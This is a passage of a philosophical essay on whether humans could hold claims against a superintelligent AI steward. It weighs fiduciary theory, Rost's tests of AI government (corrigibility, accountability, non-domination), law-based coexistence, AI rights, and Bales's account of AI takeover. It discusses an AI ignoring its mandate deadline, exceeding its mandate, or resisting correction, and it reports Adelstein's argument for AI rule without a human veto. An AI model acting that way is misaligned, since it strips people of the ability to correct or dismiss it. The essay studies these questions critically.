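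A claim also has to be against someone who can have duties. A landslide that destroys a village wrongs nobody, because it can't respond to moral reasons. If a superintelligence couldn't either, people would have no claims against it, though they might have claims against its builders. Bostrom's paperclip-making machine may be like this. A machine that understood why it should stop and carried on anyway would be much more like a human wrongdoer. People would therefore have the clearest claims against an AI that can respond to moral reasons, which also seems to be the kind least likely to violate them.

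### Where a claim could come from

If Raz is right about rights, people's interests are enough to give them a claim against an AI steward. Their need for food, safety and some control over their lives could put a capable agent under a duty to them, whoever had appointed it and even without a founding document. But any other being with interests could have such claims too. A superintelligence that also looked after billions of conscious machines might conclude in good faith that the machines' interests usually outweighed human ones, in which case people would still have claims but would often be overruled.

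Pope Leo XIV opens *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), his encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, by warning that humanity could choose to build a new Tower of Babel. His chapter on the foundations of Catholic social teaching begins with the human person as the image of God, then turns to "the equal dignity of all human beings" and the supreme value of human rights. This is the usual Catholic order, in which people have rights because God gave them dignity. This dignity does not depend on intelligence, and the Vatican's doctrinal office wrote in 2024 that it cannot be lost.

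On this view, people would not forfeit their status by being less capable than a superintelligence, just as an infant does not forfeit it by being less capable than a professor. But a machine that didn't believe in God would need another reason to accept that humans have this status. Even a machine that sincerely accepted it could still make all the decisions.

One of Leo's principles, subsidiarity, would limit an AI steward. As Pius XI set it out in 1931, a larger body acts unjustly if it takes over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Towns and families would therefore go on running whatever they could run adequately, even if the machine would do it better.

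An agreement at the founding would give people more definite claims, because they could point to its wording. The machine may not really have agreed to anything, though. A lawyer can decline to be a trustee, but a machine can't if its makers trained it to want the job. If it accepted while its makers could still switch it off, it might later say, with some justification, that it had accepted under threat.

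The Canadian legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent has a fiduciary theory of the state, which Tony Rost discusses in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. On this theory, a state has authority because of the duties it owes its people, even if they didn't choose it and it knows no more than they do. It must act in their interest, and the arrangement must be revocable. If the theory were extended to machines, an AI would owe people a trustee's duties from the moment it gained power over them, even if it had seized that power.

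The US Supreme Court's 1886 ruling on Native nations also derived power from a duty, but it gave the tribes no way to revoke that power. Rost thinks fiduciary theory is the theory that most readily allows AI government, but also the one that a large gap in ability undermines most, because people who can't judge a trustee's work can't sensibly decide whether to dismiss the trustee. An AI that nobody could dismiss would have a fiduciary's duties but not a fiduciary's authority.

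Interests and the fiduciary theory seem the most dependable grounds for a claim, since they apply however the AI came to power. For those who accept it, Leo's account of dignity gives people better protection against being outweighed.

### Rule by those who know best

The American political scientist Robert Dahl set out the standard modern case against rule by guardians in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). His case bears on whether it would be foolish to insist on a right to dismiss an AI that really did know better than people. Plato wanted philosophers to rule because they knew what was good. Dahl answered that guardians would need to know what was good, be virtuous enough to pursue it and have the technical skill to achieve it. Nobody, he argued, had shown that any group met these demands. A physicist can estimate how many people a missile would kill, but she can't learn from physics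 what risk of war is worth taking to deter an enemy.

Dahl also distinguished delegating a decision from giving up control of it. A patient may take her doctor's advice for years and still be free to ignore it or find another doctor.

A superintelligence might have the knowledge Dahl thought guardians could never have. In that case, Rost argues, opponents of guardianship would have to rely on deeper objections, such as the philosopher David Estlund's point that being an expert doesn't make someone the boss. Dahl's distinction between delegating and giving up control would also still hold, because it doesn't depend on the doctor being ignorant.

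Rost then tests a fairly modest form of AI government. He imagines a system that far surpasses people at governing but has authority only over a fixed area, such as checking whether countries are keeping a treaty. Humans can override it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. He also assumes that it at least tries to do its job. He draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research:

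| Test | What people need | The difficulty | Rost's view of the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Reasons they can follow and assess | Its reasoning may be beyond any human | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Openness, answers and penalties | Overseers can't judge its work for themselves | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | The ability to correct it or shut it down | It must accept limits it could overcome | Depends on technical progress, though this is disputed |
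| Non-domination | Effective control over its power | Its power comes from the gap in ability | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Authority only where local bodies can't cope | It does almost everything better, so its job keeps growing | Structural, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Failures that stay contained | Everyone depends on one system | Structural, but better design might help |

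Rost calls a failure structural if any version of the proposal would have it. He distinguishes two reasons why people might not understand the system. They might lack the tools to see how it reached a decision, which engineers could perhaps fix, or they might see every step and still be unable to follow it. Political philosophers such as John Rawls wanted governments to justify their power with reasons that citizens could assess, and they had no cause to ask what would count as a justification if nobody could assess the reasons.

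He also points out that safeguards on a superintelligence would tend to fail together, because the explanations, the questioning and the penalties would all depend on overseers who couldn't judge its work. A central bank, by contrast, may explain itself badly, but its governor still has to face questions from politicians, who can appoint someone else next time.

### Whether the gap decides the answer

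Rost considers the objection that a system which always outperformed everyone was perhaps bound to fail tests designed for human governments, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability, while an American court's use of secret software in criminal sentencing partly failed on legitimacy.

His reply shows that the tests don't condemn everything. But Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer judge the AI well enough for the usual safeguards to work, so it is unsurprising that the safeguards fail. His explanation of which ones fail and why is more useful.

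The definition also leaves open whether a very capable AI would be impossible to judge on every matter or only on some. People can often check what they couldn't have produced. Someone who could never design a dam can tell whether water comes out of her tap, and a mathematician may be able to check a proof she would never have found. Rost argues that such an AI could influence the measures people used to judge it, and could change the world so much that nobody would know how things would have gone without it. This is a serious problem for judging whether its economic policy is working, but much less of one for judging a woman's complaint that it won't let her leave town.

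The permanence of the gap also matters. If people expected to catch up, the machine's rule would be more like a parent's, or like that of a Roman dictator, who held emergency power for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after 16 days. The Romans could expect a dictator to step down partly because, if he stayed on, he would have to face other Romans about as capable as he was.

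Much of Rost's result, especially on domination, depends on the assumption of permanent inequality. Someone who thinks the inequality will be small or brief, or who hopes to prevent it, doesn't have to accept that result. But people who want a superintelligence to govern because it would always be better at governing already share the assumption, so they can't object to it.

### One law for people and machines

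The economist Robin Hanson would rather rely on law than on robots' values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. A pensioner has few skills to offer, so she mainly wants neighbours who obey the law and respect her property, and she can put up with their odd opinions. If the robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, Hanson thinks people could live long and comfortably on their savings.

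He gives the robots a selfish reason to obey the law. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he proposes strong legal enforcement of contracts through which older generations save for retirement and pay younger ones to stay loyal. He argues that later generations would hesitate to break these contracts because other contracts that their own society would depend on might then start to fail.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains the obvious objection, which is that a creature able to take people's property would seem to gain by doing so whenever it could use the property so much better that the benefit would cover the cost of stealing it. The writer had nonetheless come to agree in part with Hanson.

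American history gives little reason to expect the unravelling. Georgia gave away Cherokee land by lottery and Congress broke the Medicine Lodge Treaty, but American courts went on enforcing contracts between settlers because they treated Native nations as a separate kind of party. Hanson wants one law for everybody, which would rule out such separate treatment, but the robots would have to keep humans under that law even though excluding them would be easy.

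The robots might also need law less than people do. According to the lecture abstract *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (University of Oxford, 2024), people have reason to value rules because they can process only limited information, play favourites, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, and agents without those limits have less reason to value the rule of law. Kolt (2026), however, in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete with people and with each other. If he is right, they will have some stake in the legal system. But if machines also came to write the laws and decide the cases, humans would depend on them for fair treatment there too.

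A machine that cared about people would do more for them than one that merely traded with them. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* makes this point against Hanson by comparing the benefits of trading with the world economy to those of having the world economy want above all to please you. But an economy that stopped wanting to please you wouldn't have broken any agreement, as a trading partner would if they took your money and delivered nothing.

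In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose protecting people by giving AIs rights. They argue that humans and AIs are likely to end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Suppose people fear that AIs will disarm them, and AIs fear that people will switch them off. If the other side is about to attack, striking first is safer. If it isn't, striking still removes the danger for good. So both sides attack, although both would have been better off at peace.

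Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small deals that benefit both, and so have more to lose from a war. They want economic rights in particular. According to an earlier summary of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one people have given some animals, would have little effect on its own.

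That should worry people who hope for a kind steward, because such a steward would offer them roughly a right not to be needlessly harmed. Trade could give them more, as long as they had something useful to the machines. It would work best with machines that were dangerous but still needed people. A machine that needed nothing from people would have much less to lose by cheating them. Congress was in a similar position when it dealt with Lone Wolf.

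### Rival machines and reserved powers

People might also have several AIs watch one another. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, suggests governments might hand over power only if leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind all agreed on the plan, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. Rost, who analyses only a single system, thinks several systems with different goals could make a collapse less likely and might also ease the problem of domination.

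But rival guardians help a ward only if one of them will take up her complaint. Ethiopia and Liberia tried to do this for the people of South West Africa, and the court ruled that they had no right to bring the complaint. AI stewards would need a rule more like Spain's for the Mar Menor, which lets anyone sue on the lagoon's behalf. A person could then take a grievance against one AI steward to another, but would still need the second to be willing to take it up and powerful enough to act on it.

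People could also keep some powers, such as a veto, an off switch or a vote every few years on whether the machine should continue. If its mandate lapsed unless they renewed it, they could legally end its rule by doing nothing. But if the machine were strong enough to ignore the deadline, this would work only if it chose to comply. Rost sees only a few ways to ensure that it would. It might be built to value accepting correction, or to have limits it could not get round, however intelligent it was, but nobody has shown how to achieve either in a superintelligence. It might also decide through its own reasoning to accept correction because it wanted people to trust it.

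People can also lose reserved powers without any conflict. Legislators may see how well the machine handles one job and give it others. In an epidemic or a financial crash, it may exceed its mandate, succeed and get approval afterwards. Problems also overlap, so a machine in charge of the climate would soon have to deal with farming. Rost describes all these routes and notes that the legislators would be acting democratically each time they gave the machine more to do. After some decades, people might still have a veto but lack the experience to use it, like the woman of 24 who has never read a bank statement.

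### The case for handing over

Some people would welcome the loss of that veto. Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gave his personal view in an essay he wrote as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought. He thinks AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because they could be more virtuous than people, much more intelligent and fast enough to keep up with rapid change. He wants AIs that keep thinking about ethics and sometimes change their minds, and he is very worried about machines that permanently preserve the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century.

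His best argument is that nearly every past society did things that now seem monstrous, so ours probably does too. He suspects that people are neglecting the suffering of wild animals and will neglect conscious machines, which could eventually vastly outnumber humans. He doesn't think good advice would be enough, because people who conclude that they should stop eating meat or give away most of their money rarely do so.

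He would hand over power only if there were strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, and if they were good at philosophy, had stable preferences and had proved themselves on lower-stakes work, such as running a company. If the handover came early, he would want a legal way for people to take back control. He has also discussed with Forethought how a handover might happen, for example by electing an AI as president or giving conscious machines political rights.

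He denies that people would have much to complain about. They already let representatives decide for them, and children don't vote. If conscious machines come to outnumber people, leaving power with humans would disenfranchise far more beings than handing it over would. As a compromise, humans could keep the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. But he would not let people veto the AIs' decisions. He compares such a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

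Chess isn't a good comparison for AI stewardship, because everyone agrees what winning means and a bad move hurts only the player. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can refuse an operation, however brilliant the surgeon, because it is her body. Elected representatives aren't a good comparison either, since voters can remove them and children get the vote when they grow up.

Adelstein is much more persuasive about decisions that affect others. If humanity were about to create a billion machines that could suffer and then ignore them, it could hardly complain if something stopped it. Luck's story of the war on the aliens supports the same conclusion. But this is an argument for giving the machines claims of their own and someone to represent them. It doesn't show that an AI should decide how people live with each other.

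Conscious machines with votes might take power legitimately. Humans would then be a minority of citizens, which is better than being wards, because citizens can go to court and ally with other voters. One danger is that machines are easy to copy, so a company could win an election by making a million loyal ones the week before.

### Running the world and running one's life

Adelstein's compromise would leave people in charge of their own affairs but not of the future as a whole. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, helps to show what they would lose. He distinguishes three forms of disempowerment:

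- Domination, in which AIs have illegitimate power over people. He contrasts this with a basketball coach who decides how the team trains, with the players' consent and for their benefit.
- Incapacitation, in which people can no longer find food and shelter, make friends or otherwise build good lives.
- Disenfranchisement, in which humanity no longer influences how civilisation develops.

People could be disenfranchised and still be able to run their own lives. A carpenter might choose her work, her friends and her town while machines made all the decisions about war, energy and space. She might hardly notice the change, since one person among eight billion has little say in such things now. She might even have more control over her own life than before, if the machines cured her arthritis and paid her rent.

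But collective power also protects personal control. Without it, if a machine later decided that carpentry was too dangerous, the carpenter could not vote anyone out or join a movement able to reverse the decision. Bales adds that human influence over big decisions is a safeguard against extinction, because many of the people who now make them want humanity to survive. Adelstein's solar system would be much safer if people kept enough power to defend it.

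Bales doesn't think all this is likely. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AIs to gain extreme power, and that the case for expecting this is speculative. But he thinks that if AIs became capable enough and took over armies and economies, they could probably dominate people, even if they never did.

### The old objections again

The objections to human stewardship of nature apply differently when an AI is the steward of people. Palmer's objection to the origins of the word "steward" matters no more here than it did for the marsh. Lovelock's objection about the steward's ignorance would be weaker, since a superintelligence might understand medicine or the climate far better than people do. Unlike a reef, people could also tell the steward when it was making them miserable.

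Palmer's other complaints are more serious here. A machine that treated people as a resource would be worse than one that treated a forest that way, because people would know, and they might spend their lives trying to remain useful or interesting enough to keep. Her absent landlord would also take an odd form, since the people who founded the trust would still be living on the estate but might have no way to make the steward listen.

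Bauckham and Plumwood's objection to putting one kind of being above the rest also becomes stronger when the guarded are people, because people, unlike rivers, notice when they are talked down to. Kolodny's account of inferiority doesn't strictly cover relations with a machine, but people can still submit to one.

The worry about a steward who interprets its own instructions grows the most when the steward is an AI. Anthropic, for instance, hopes that its AI model Claude will be good according to a "true, universal ethics" if there is one, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval. A superintelligence with instructions like that would have to work out for itself what they required. Human stewards of a river have the same freedom, but people, unlike a river, can say that their steward has misunderstood them, and they are often the best evidence of whether it has.

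An AI steward that asked people what they wanted and then overruled them would need a better justification than a river's guardian, who has to guess what is good for it. The steward might have one in an emergency, as doctors may when a man refuses food because he thinks his family is poisoning him. It is hard to see how it could justify overruling a competent adult every time it disagreed with her about how she should live.
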